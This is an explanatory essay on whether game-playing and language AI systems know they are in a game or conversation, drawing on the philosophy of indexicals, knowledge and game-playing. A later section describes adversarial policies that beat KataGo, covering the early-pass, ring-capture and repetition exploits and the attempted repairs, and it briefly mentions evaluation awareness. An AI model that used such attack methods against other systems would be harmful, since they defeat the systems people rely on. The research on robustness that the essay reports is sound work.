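# Do systems that play or talk fluently know that they are in a game or a conversation?

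## What would it be to know that one is in a game or a conversation?

Computer programs play board games better than any human, keep up long conversations and describe photographs in fluent sentences. Whether such a program knows that it is playing, talking or looking at a picture is a separate question from how well it performs. Philosophers have studied this question through work on games, reference and self-knowledge, psychologists through tests for animals and children, and computer scientists by looking inside trained systems and testing their behavior.

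In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against the South Korean professional Lee Sedol and won four. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, a Scientific American column written during the match, put Lee among the top three players in the world. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (Lyre, 2019) explains that the program first learned from a database of millions of human moves, until it could recommend moves much as an expert would, and then improved by playing against itself.

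Someone who says that AlphaGo knew it was playing Go is claiming more than that it played well, which nobody disputes. The further claim could be about what the program represented, or about what it would have done in a different situation. There are at least four such claims, and one can be true without the others.

### Four things the phrase can mean

The most modest sense of knowing that one is in a game or a conversation is state tracking, which means representing the current position within the activity. In Go, this includes which points hold stones, whose turn it is and which group is one move from capture. In a conversation, it includes whom "she" refers to and which questions are still unanswered. It is hard to see how anything could play Go well without some version of this.

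Context recognition is the ability to tell what kind of activity one is in. Gomoku, in which the aim is to get five stones in a row, can use the same board and stones as Go, and a player who recognises the context can tell which game is under way. The equivalent in conversation is telling a live exchange from a film script or a transcript of other people talking. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, is a special case. A system can track the state of a game without recognising the context. Lantz, in *How to Play a Game*, imagines a minimal Blackjack player as a tiny creature that "could never distinguish between Blackjack and Gin Rummy." To follow a rule such as "take another card below 17", it needs only the current total.

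Another part of this knowledge is self-location, which means representing that one is oneself a party to the activity, and which party. A Go player represents that White's stones are her own. Someone in a conversation represents that the "you" in "what do you think?" refers to himself. Imagine a strong player who believes he is guessing White's moves in a recorded game, when in fact his guesses are sent to a board where a live opponent answers them. He recognises Go and understands the position, but he doesn't know that he is White. The example is less contrived than it looks, since AlphaGo's early training on human games was roughly this kind of guessing exercise.

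Regard for rules and stakes means treating one's moves as bound by the activity's rules, and distinguishing what matters only inside the activity from what matters outside it. A Go player with this regard won't place a stone on an occupied point, even when it would win. She also understands that capturing stones harms nobody, just as an actor understands that a threat spoken in an improvised scene differs from the same words spoken in earnest. A small child can know that she is playing, and which colour is hers, and still slide a stone across the board because she dislikes where it is. (Lantz considers a child who barely grasps the rules to be, in some ways, the quintessential game player.) Conversely, a referee program can enforce a game's rules by rejecting illegal moves without being a player.

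"Understanding" a game or a conversation can mean any of these four things, so two people who disagree about whether a program understands what it is doing may have different ones in mind. The word therefore appears below only where one of the four is named. "Grounding" is also ambiguous. Referential grounding is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing it is about, while conversational grounding is the work speakers do to establish that they have understood each other.

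### "A game is being played" and "I am playing"

Self-location needs separate treatment because no amount of general information about the activity supplies it. The standard example comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, hoping to warn whoever was spilling it, until he realised that it was coming from his own cart. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to see to his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

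Describing the new belief without the word "I", as the belief that John Perry is making a mess, does not explain why he stopped unless he also believed that he was John Perry, which brings the "I" back. Suppose Perry sees his reflection, takes it for another shopper in the next aisle, and says "he is making a mess". What he says is true and is about himself, but he walks faster instead of stopping. The same is true of beliefs about times and places. A professor who has believed for hours that the meeting starts at noon gets up only when he believes that it starts now. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

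Philosophers call words such as "I", "now" and "here" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry's own solution separates what a person believes from the state in which he believes it. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state that goes with the sentence "I am making a mess". People look in their carts because they are in that state.

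Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, rebuilt the theory of belief around such cases. He took a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a property to be the set of possible beings that have it. On his account, to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. For example, to believe that a certain glue dissolves in acetone is to ascribe to oneself the property of living in a world where it does. Every proposition has a matching property of this kind. Some properties have no matching proposition, because they belong to one inhabitant of a world and not to another, and a set of whole worlds can't distinguish between the two. Being the player with the white stones is such a property. Lewis called belief, understood as self-ascription, *de se*, "about oneself".

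His most extreme example has two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit, and so know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Despite knowing every fact about the world, neither knows which of the two gods he is.

So a system could represent that a program is playing Lee Sedol in Seoul, which colour the program has and how the game stands, without representing that it is that program. Lewis also discusses Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac from an earlier paper by Perry, who is lost in the Stanford library and reads his own biography without learning that it is his. Lewis argues that reading can help Lingens only because he also has his present perceptual situation to go on. If he learns that exactly one person is in a situation like this one, and that this person is Lingens,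 he can work out who he is. A language model whose training text includes descriptions of that same model would seem to be in a similar position. It could not learn from the descriptions alone that it is the model described, and would also have to use the input it is processing at the moment.

Not everyone accepts that action needs an inner "I". *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that an agent does not, in general, have to take into account the relation between an indexical and its referent in order to act. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are some essential indexicals in the sense he intended in 1979. Go programs are a fair example for the dissenters. To choose a good move, a program needs to register which colour is to move, which is a fact about the position. When AlphaGo played against itself, it supplied the moves for both sides,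 so nothing in those games depended on its being one player rather than the other. Good play is therefore poor evidence of self-location. Better evidence would come from a situation where the right thing for a party to do differs from the right thing for an onlooker to do, as it did in the supermarket.

### Telling one situation from another

Context recognition also has a philosophical theory behind it. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) imagines Henry pointing out a barn to his son as they drive through the countryside. Henry sees it clearly, and it is a barn. But he doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he would have called one of those a barn too. Goldman expects most readers to withdraw the claim that Henry knows it is a barn once they learn about the facades. On his account, a person knows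 something only if he can distinguish the actual situation, in which it is true, from any relevant possible situation in which it is false.

This yields a counterfactual test. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her for Judy, but Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. If Sam would also have taken Trudy for Judy, and Trudy is a relevant possibility, he does not know that the woman he sees is Judy. Sam need not be able to say which cues he uses, so the test is easy to apply to animals, infants and machines, which cannot be relied on to explain themselves. For AlphaGo, the test is how the program would process the stones on the board if they belonged to a game of gomoku. If it would process them exactly as it processes Go, it cannot tell the two games apart, even if it has only ever played Go.

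The difficulty is deciding which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asks whether facades would matter if they stood only in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was gone, and he leaves the question open. In *The New Relevant Alternatives Theory*, Vogel (1999) calls the later form of the theory "deeply defective", both as a reply to scepticism and as an account of what we know. This is a problem when judging machines, because anyone free to choose the alternatives can grant or deny knowledge to almost anything. Nearly any Go program could be built to tell a Go position from an empty input, but no player, human or machine, can tell a real match from a perfect imitation.

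The verdict about Henry is also less secure than philosophers once assumed. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, suggested that the ordinary concept of knowledge may never have given a stable verdict that he doesn't know. In 2014 Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, tested a version with fake houses on 234 people in New Jersey and New York, and analysed the answers of the 169 who passed the comprehension questions. On a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"), people gave the man who saw a real house among the fakes an average of 4.11 if he had not yet passed any fakes, and 4.51 if he had passed many. For an ordinary cow, with no fake cows around, the averages were 5.05 and 5.19. People were somewhat less willing to say that the man knew he saw a house, but on the whole they said he did. Participants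 over 30 were much closer to the philosophers' view than younger ones. *Further Insights on Fake Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, a follow-up, found no sign that attitudes to risk explain such verdicts.

The test still works if one names the alternatives instead of leaving them to intuition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view called contrastivism, on which one knows, for example, that Fred rather than Arjuna or Diego is due to visit. Claims about programs can take the same form. A program might be able to tell Go from chess but not from gomoku. It might be able to tell a conversation from a news article, but not whether it is conversing with a person or another program. An experimenter can check each of these claims without first settling what "know" means. The evidence then has to show what the system can tell the situation apart from. This takes a contrast case,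 an input that lacks the property in question.

### The systems

The contrasts a system has met depend on what it is and how it learned. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that an artificial neural network consists of many simple interconnected nodes, and that each connection has a numerical weight. Training adjusts these weights gradually and automatically until the network does its task well, so nobody writes the rules it ends up using. When an input arrives, the nodes compute further numbers from it, called activations. These change with every input, whereas the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. Much of the research on what a network represents consists of looking for patterns in its activations.

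A game-playing network takes a position as input and outputs a move, or a probability for each possible move. The network need not represent the input as part of a game. Lyre discusses an earlier DeepMind system that learned the Atari game Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle and ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The system received only distributions of pixels and had never encountered a real ball or wall, yet it learned to tunnel through the wall to get the ball behind it.

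A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and estimates how probable every possible next token is. During training, a procedure compares this estimate with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. The model writes by repeating this prediction, one token after another. A vision-language model learns from images as well as text. In one common method, it learns to predict whether an image and a caption belong together, so images and descriptions with related content end up with similar vectors.

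A network trained only on Go positions has never had to distinguish Go from anything else. A language model trains on a mix of texts, such as interviews, plays, manuals and forum arguments, and it can predict the next word more easily if it registers what kind of text it is processing. We should therefore expect it to recognize context to some degree. The same reasoning doesn't extend to self-location, because nearly all of that text records what people said to each other, which puts the model in the position of the player who guesses at White's moves.

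This report leaves open whether any of these systems is conscious. Each of the four abilities concerns what a system represents and how its behaviour would change if the situation changed, and researchers can investigate both by varying the input, observing the output and examining the activations. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly discuss what connects a model's internal states to the world while setting aside whether the model has any mental properties. An answer about consciousness would not settle the other questions anyway, since Perry was fully conscious in the supermarket and still did not know who was spilling the sugar.

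## Does playing a game perfectly show which game is being played?

Computer scientists call the rule a game-playing network uses to choose its moves a policy. They write it π(a|s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. If a player always makes the same move in the same position, its policy gives that move a probability of 1 and every other move 0. The blackjack rule "take another card below 17" is a policy of this kind.

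The definition doesn't specify what the states represent. One could write a policy as a table that lists the move probabilities for each position. A clerk could follow the table without knowing whether the positions describe stones, troops or the valves of a cooling plant. Lyre discusses a conversational version from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a program that keeps up a conversation by looking up sentences in a ready-made table. Block was arguing against the idea that intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence. Policies raise a narrower problem, which arises however intelligent the player is, because a single policy can be perfect for two different games.

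### Number Scrabble

In Number Scrabble, which Herbert Simon described in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9. Neither may pick a number that has already gone, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. There are exactly eight ways to make 15 from three different numbers in that range: 9+5+1, 9+4+2, 8+6+1, 8+5+2, 8+4+3, 7+6+2, 7+5+3 and 6+5+4. All eight appear as lines in this magic square:

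| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The rows are 2+7+6, 9+5+1 and 4+3+8, the columns 2+9+4, 7+5+3 and 6+1+8, and the diagonals 2+5+8 and 6+5+4. These eight lines are the eight sums, so a player who holds three numbers that make 15 also holds three cells in a line, and vice versa. Picking a number is therefore the same as marking its cell, and the game is noughts and crosses.

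Here is a short game in both forms. Ann goes first and plays crosses.

| Turn | Number Scrabble | Noughts and crosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann picks 5 | Cross in the centre |
| 2 | Ben picks 7 | Nought in the top middle |
| 3 | Ann picks 6 | Cross in the top right |
| 4 | Ben picks 4 | Nought in the bottom left |
| 5 | Ann picks 8 | Cross in the bottom right |
| 6 | Ben picks 2 | Nought in the top left |
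| 7 | Ann picks 1 | Cross in the middle right |

Ann's 6 threatens 6+5+4, so Ben has to take 4, which blocks a diagonal on the grid. Her 8 then makes two threats, 8+5+2 and 8+6+1, and he can stop only one. She wins with 6, 1 and 8, the right-hand column. Ben's mistake was answering 5 with 7. He could have drawn by choosing any even number instead, just as a player facing a cross in the centre can draw by taking any corner.

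A program could record either game as a list of nine entries, in order from 1 to 9, with 0 for free, + for "mine" and − for "my opponent's". Just before turn 5, Ann's list is 0, 0, 0, −, +, +, −, 0, 0. From there only 1 and 8 force a win. A policy is perfect if it secures, from every position, the best result that the position allows against any opponent. A perfect policy must therefore divide all its probability between 1 and 8 here, for example π(1|s) = π(8|s) = ½. These moves are right whether the eighth entry stands for the number 8 or for the bottom-right square.

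Let *f* send each number to its square, and each Number Scrabble position to the matching position on the grid. Any policy π for Number Scrabble then gives a policy π′ for noughts and crosses, defined by π′(f(a)|f(s)) = π(a|s). Because *f* matches free numbers with free squares and winning sums with winning lines, every game under π has a counterpart under π′ with the same length and result. So π is perfect exactly when π′ is. If the program receives the nine-entry list in both cases, π and π′ are the same policy.

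Someone who sees only perfect moves therefore can't tell whether the player thinks it is collecting numbers or filling in a grid. Weaker play might reveal more. A person who adds in his head will probably overlook threats that are obvious on the grid, and his mistakes and pauses could show that he is adding.

Perfect play doesn't show which game is being played, even if the player taught itself. Lyre thinks that Block's objection is much weaker against self-learning programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. That may be right about intelligence. But suppose two copies of a learning program start with the same weights and make the same random choices. One learns Number Scrabble and the other noughts and crosses, both from nine-entry lists and with the same reward for a win. They will make the same moves, adjust their weights in the same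 way and end up identical.

### The same steps inside

Two programs with the same policy can still work differently. One might add up numbers and compare the total with 15, while the other checks eight stored lines, and a programmer could tell them apart by reading the code. In "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), the philosopher Jerry Fodor described a case in which even the code is the same. According to Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Fodor's paper targets AI in general and procedural semantics in particular, roughly the view that an expression's meaning to a computer is the procedure the computer runs for it.

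Fodor, following a suggestion by Georges Rey, imagined one program that simulates the Six Day War and another that simulates a game of chess. In his example, which Rapaport (2015) quotes in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, the "internal career" of a machine running one program is "identical, step by step" to that of a machine running the other. If such a pair is possible, a complete record of the machine's workings would not show whether it was simulating the war or the chess game. Rapaport asks whether the second program plays chess or only simulates it, and whether the pair amounts to one algorithm or two, but he doesn't answer either question.

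He also gives an arithmetic example from Michael Rescorla. Two computers run the same short program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, but one uses base-10 notation and the other base 13. Given the numerals "115" and "20", the base-10 machine correctly outputs "5". In base 13, those numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1, so the operations that are correct on the base-10 machine would be an error on the base-13 machine.

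Wittgenstein had used chess to raise a further doubt, about whether an activity is a game at all. In section 200 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines two people from a tribe that has no games sitting at a chessboard and going through the moves of a game. An onlooker would say they were playing chess. He then imagines them yelling and stamping their feet instead, in a way that suitable rules would translate into a game of chess. He asks whether we would still want to say they were playing a game, and what right we would have to say so. A perfect chess policy could be translated in the same way into a perfect policy for yelling and stamping.

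Lyre raises a similar problem about the Breakout program, which received only pixels, whereas a human player sees a paddle, a ball and a wall. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*, makes the same point about Space Invaders, where the program does not know that the signals it processes depict aliens. Taylor adds that the algorithm is almost completely generic, and that DeepMind also applied it to the cooling systems of a Google data centre. Taylor's example is weaker than Fodor's, because a program trained on cooling ends up with a different policy from one trained on Space Invaders. But it does show that the learning method needs no information about which kind of problem it is working on.

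Lyre leaves open that the Breakout program's states mean something. He separates meaning as reference, which the word "tree" has because it picks out trees, from meaning as functional role. A chess knight refers to nothing, and it is a knight because it differs from the other pieces and moves as the rules allow. Similarly, a group of pixels may play the role of the ball within the program, if the network represents the group as a stable pattern and connects it with how that pattern regularly behaves. Lyre thinks it reasonable to suppose that this covers everything that matters *in* the game. That seems right, but it amounts to state tracking, and Number Scrabble and noughts and crosses share all their functional roles. For example, the number 5 in the first game and the centre square in the second each belong to four winning combinations.

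### Would a richer game have a double?

The more structure a program's behaviour reflects, the fewer existing activities it will fit. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares and eight lines, so perhaps it's no surprise that something else fits it. A war that matched chess step by step would need 64 places and units that move like bishops and knights, which no real war has. The philosopher Robert Cummins, quoted by Dietrich in *Semantics and the Computational Paradigm in Cognitive Psychology* (1989), made a related observation about ciphers. A single numeral in a cipher could mean anything if taken alone, but its meaning is constrained because all the numerals together must yield a coherent message.

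Two rich domains rarely share a structure by accident, but it does happen. Rapaport cites a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that, after a few modifications, also solves Sudoku puzzles. He also repeats an anecdote from the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists puzzling over a molecular structure and thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, because everything they said made sense as lattice theory. He told them the solution in the terms of lattice theory, and they understood it as chemistry. If the story is accurate, a conversation between experts can go perfectly well even when they have different beliefs about its subject.

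Anyone can also make a double, a game with the same structure, by relabelling, as Wittgenstein did when he turned chess moves into yells and stamps. If no other game had the structure of Go, we could be fairly confident that AlphaGo's states concerned Go positions, but only because of which games exist. We would still not know whether AlphaGo could tell Go from gomoku, even though gomoku is not a double of Go and a good move in one can be a poor move in the other.

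### Does history settle it?

We can choose between two readings more directly by asking where the inputs came from and what people do with the outputs. If one of Fodor's machines gets its data from reports of the fighting in 1967 and the other from a chessboard, it is natural to say that the first is about the war and the second about chess. Causal theories of reference would support this, since they hold that a state is about whatever stands in the right causal relation to it.

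Wittgenstein emphasized practice. Lyre recounts Wittgenstein's story of a god who creates, in the middle of a wilderness, an exact copy of part of England that lasts for two minutes. One of its inhabitants does just what an English mathematician does when calculating. On Lyre's reading, he is not calculating, because no practice of mathematics surrounds him. Lyre concludes that, on this view, AlphaGo likewise does not play Go, because it lacks the shared public practice of the game.

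If the surrounding practice decides what an activity is, one could also argue that AlphaGo was playing Go in Seoul. Its moves went onto a real board, against a professional, in a match that millions of people followed as Go. Either way, the practice belongs to the people around the program and may not be evidence of what the program distinguishes.

A person can also do something without knowing what it is. Rapaport remembers the first time he taught a course that included spreadsheets, which he had never used. His teaching assistant told him to enter numbers in two cells and a formula in a third. He did so with no idea that he was adding two integers, and when she told him, he asked why she hadn't said so at the start. Rapaport leaves it open whether he was adding. If he was, because that is what people use such formulas for, then history and use determined what he was doing even though he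 didn't know it at the time.

A case from the philosopher Stephen Stich, which Dietrich discusses, shows why this gap is hard to close. Suppose someone made an exact physical duplicate of you yesterday. You have thoughts about your dead great-grandmother, but your duplicate never had the right causal connection to her, so on a causal theory its matching thoughts are not about her. It will still behave exactly as you do. Stich concluded that psychology should do without the notion of reference. Dietrich disagrees, and ascribes the same content to both of you because you both compute the same function. Neither thinks the missing causal link would make the duplicate act differently.

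The same holds for two machines that are identical inside but have different histories. Their histories can make one a war simulator and the other a chess player, but they will respond to the same input in the same way, so neither machine can use the difference in history to tell war from chess. A system's history affects whether it recognizes its context only if that history has left a trace in the system, for example because training rewarded different responses to the two activities. An experimenter can then look for the trace.

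### Is it up to the observer?

Perhaps there is no fact about which game a machine is playing beyond how people interpret it. According to *Interpretational Semantics*, a device adds if it satisfies a function that someone can interpret as addition. Pressing the device's buttons produces a display, and people interpret the presses as a pair of numbers and the display as their sum.

Dietrich argues that nobody can explain what a computer does without interpreting its states, and that the choice of interpretation depends on the explainer's goals. His example is an unfamiliar calculator that outputs 4 when someone enters "2 2 +" but does nothing useful with "2 + 2". We say that it adds and requires the plus sign last. We could have treated its failure to respond to "2 + 2" as the interesting function, but people in our culture use calculators for sums. People with no concept of addition would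 form a different theory of the device. Dietrich sees nothing unscientific in this, since explanatory goals affect theories in physics too.

On this view, a program with the perfect policy plays Number Scrabble for one observer and noughts and crosses for another, and neither observer is mistaken. This removes the puzzle about what the program's states are really about, but not every question about the program. Dietrich himself describes a kind of meaning that does not depend on an observer. When a computer evaluates the Lisp expression "(+ x 1)", it has to look up the value of x, say 6, before it can go on, so x has a meaning for the machine as well as for us. Likewise, a plus in the fifth place of the nine-entry list affects which moves the program makes, whatever anyone calls the game.

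What the program would do where the two games differ doesn't depend on the observer either. Just before turn 7 of Ann and Ben's game, Ann holds 5, 6 and 8 and Ben holds 7, 4 and 2. If someone then announces that the target is now 16, a player who has been adding should take 3, because 5+8+3 makes 16. A player who has only been looking at a grid has no reason to change plans and will still want 1, which completes the right-hand column. This is Goldman's test with a named alternative, and a person's choice would be good evidence of which game she took herself to be playing. The announcement can't affect a program that receives only the list of nine entries. It will pick 1 under either description, so there is little reason to say that it takes itself to be playing one game rather than the other.

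## Does playing a game require seeing it as a game?

In the ordinary sense of the word, the program with the nine-entry list plays Number Scrabble, and plays it perfectly. Some philosophers think a player must also have a certain attitude to the rules, and making good moves does not guarantee that attitude.

### Accepting the rules

Bernard Suits gave the best-known definition of playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978). It has four parts. A game has a goal that one could describe and achieve without playing, such as getting a golf ball into a hole. Suits called this the prelusory goal (from the Latin *ludus*, game). The rules permit some means of reaching it, the lusory means, such as hitting the ball with a club. They also forbid more efficient means, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. Finally, players have a lusory attitude, which means they accept the rules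 just because doing so makes the activity possible. Suits summarised playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Suppose two men hit the same shots on the same course, one because he wants a round of golf and the other because a guard will shoot him if he touches the ball with his hand. By Suits's definition, only the first is playing. The prelusory goal of chess is an arrangement of pieces in which the enemy king cannot escape, and a person could set that up by hand in seconds. A chess engine differs from both men because its software only lets it choose among legal moves, so it never passes up an easier way to win.

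John Haugeland's essay "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) argues that a lump of wood is a rook only because certain standards govern how it moves, so nobody can deal with it as a rook without being able to tell whether a move meets those standards. Haugeland thought that players must also insist on the standards. If a rook appears to have moved diagonally, a player has to look again, make her opponent take the move back or stop the game. If nobody insisted, the pieces of wood would not be rooks. Haugeland called this insistence a commitment and distinguished it from the skills that help a player win.

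Brian Cantwell Smith extended the idea from games to intelligence in general. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contrasts reckoning, which is skilled calculation with representations, with judgment, which also requires a commitment to the world they represent. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines seeming to see a coffee cup leap two inches into the air. Rather than believe it, he would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, because he checks his perceptions against a world in which cups don't leap. Haugeland's chess player treats the diagonal rook in the same way. Smith grants that game-playing systems learn for themselves how to divide their inputs into useful patterns, but he denies that they care, or "give a damn" in the phrase he borrows from Haugeland, whether the patterns are right.

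Smith also thought that anyone who takes an object to be an object must take herself to be a knower, which comes close to requiring self-location. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell agrees with him about current chatbots. Her view, which she does not present as a finding, is that they can talk about their beliefs and desires but have no self for which anything is at stake.

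Judgment is a lot to ask of a player. Someone who plays patience while listening to the radio is surely playing, though he may not care much how the game turns out. He still meets the demands that Suits and Haugeland make, because he won't put a red six on a red seven even when nobody is watching and the move would let him finish. Those demands amount to regard for rules, which a person can have without being deeply committed to anything.

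### The card, the dealer and the casino

Lantz, a game designer, compares things that follow a strategy, including a card printed with the best move for every situation in blackjack. He argues that a person who follows the card is playing blackjack but the card isn't, because a strategy is something that players choose, follow and abandon.

A blackjack dealer also follows a fixed strategy, because the rules tell her when to take a card and when to stop. If she fails to stop on 17, by mistake or on a whim, the players can halt the game and demand a reset, as tennis players would if the wind blew down the net. But a customer who takes a foolish card has just played badly. Lantz concludes that the dealer is a means of carrying out the rules rather than a player. The casino does seem to him to play, because it chooses to offer the game, sets the stakes and the number of decks, notices how it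 is doing and can stop whenever it likes.

He also asks us to imagine that the video game StarCraft 2 uses identical code for a villain the player fights in the story and an opponent the player picks from a menu marked "Play vs AI". Most people would say that the opponent from the menu plays StarCraft and the villain is just part of the game, like the net in tennis.

These comparisons suggest that being a player depends partly on one's role. The dealer knows that she is at a blackjack table and which cards are hers, so knowing that a game is going on isn't enough to make someone a player. In the StarCraft case, the role changes while the program stays the same. We should therefore be careful about inferring "it knows that it is playing" from "it plays", or the reverse.

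Lantz has a more useful criterion for knowledge. He says that to see a thing, one has to be able to pick it out from its background. This context recognition is close to Goldman's test. The card fails because it can't tell blackjack from gin rummy, but the casino passes because it can compare offering blackjack with not offering it. Lantz thinks Go programs also fail, since they are immensely complicated strategies "stuck inside the game". His evidence is that a mediocre amateur can beat the strongest of them with a trick.

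### How weak players beat KataGo

The trick works against KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers discovered the trick. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimate that with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

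The researchers trained a second program to beat KataGo. This opponent started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers began with early versions of KataGo that did no search, and switched to stronger ones whenever the opponent won often enough.

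The first weakness found in KataGo was that it passed too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and human players then usually agree which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo had trained under computer rules that skip this step, so a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The opponent left hopeless stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed while they were still there, and the opponent then passed too and won on points. The opponent won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while further play could still change the result, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

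After that weakness was fixed, they trained a new opponent, which found one that was harder to fix. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still predicts that it will win many moves after the game is already lost. Wang and colleagues found that its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

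This opponent won all 1,048 of its games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the opponent won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the version with the passing fix and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the version without it. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but at 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

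The opponent is a weak Go player that human amateurs can beat. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then used the attack without any help from a computer, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since beaten several more leading programs in the same way.

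### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a repaired network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the repaired networks. It won 47% of 400 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring, though in a slightly different way.

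Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. For the second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, a relative of the networks behind language models that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on very large groups.

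| Repaired program | Visits per move | Games won by an opponent trained to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table use rings. The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. Increasing search to 4,096 visits cut the separately trained attacker's success against the nine-round defender from 81% to 4%. That defender had also learned to beat the earlier attackers almost every time. But its skill didn't carry over smoothly to rings with a different size or different stones inside, although humans find these variants about equally easy to handle.

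Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but it can't because the rules forbid moves that repeat an earlier board position. The attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, so the mistake did not come from missing information.

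A later design combines convolutional and transformer networks. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report that it cut the attack's success rate from 70.44%, for a purely convolutional network, to 23.91%. They used 24 games that Wang's team had already published. The earlier repairs also held up against known attacks and failed only when someone trained a new attacker against them, so the 23.91% figure may understate how vulnerable the new design is.

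By August 2026 KataGo had its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports that they misread complicated fights less often. This claim is about ordinary strength, not how they cope with rings, and the transformer that Tseng's team attacked was also very strong, "just shy of superhuman" by the team's estimate.

### A blind spot or a gap in training?

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes KataGo as "totally blind to this attack". KataGo certainly fails to detect that the ring is in danger, but Lantz's argument depends on the stronger claim that KataGo is blind to the game.

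The failure looks like one of state tracking. KataGo makes a specific error in judging which stones are safe. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The clearest differences appeared in a few parts of one layer. Training against the attack changed the same parts in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This fits a gap in training better than a general ignorance of what Go is, though more training has so far failed to close that gap. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since the convolutional design has been ruled out as the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups whose flaws those copies never expose.

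Exploitable weaknesses are a poor measure of whether a player sees the game. A chess master who tends to overlook long backward moves by a bishop still knows that she is playing chess. The blackjack card is Lantz's example of something that can't see its game, yet it has no weaknesses, because it lists the best move in every situation. If someone repaired KataGo completely, it would be more like the card.

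Lantz has a better argument, which is that KataGo doesn't change its play after it loses. He says that Go programs can't see that they are "losing, over and over again, to a moron". A person would soon suspect that something was wrong and try another approach. But in the experiments KataGo was frozen and kept no record from one game to the next. Someone with severe amnesia might fall for the same trick every evening and still know each time that he was playing Go. Repeated losses under these conditions show that the player doesn't learn between games, but we can't tell from them whether it knows that it is playing a game.

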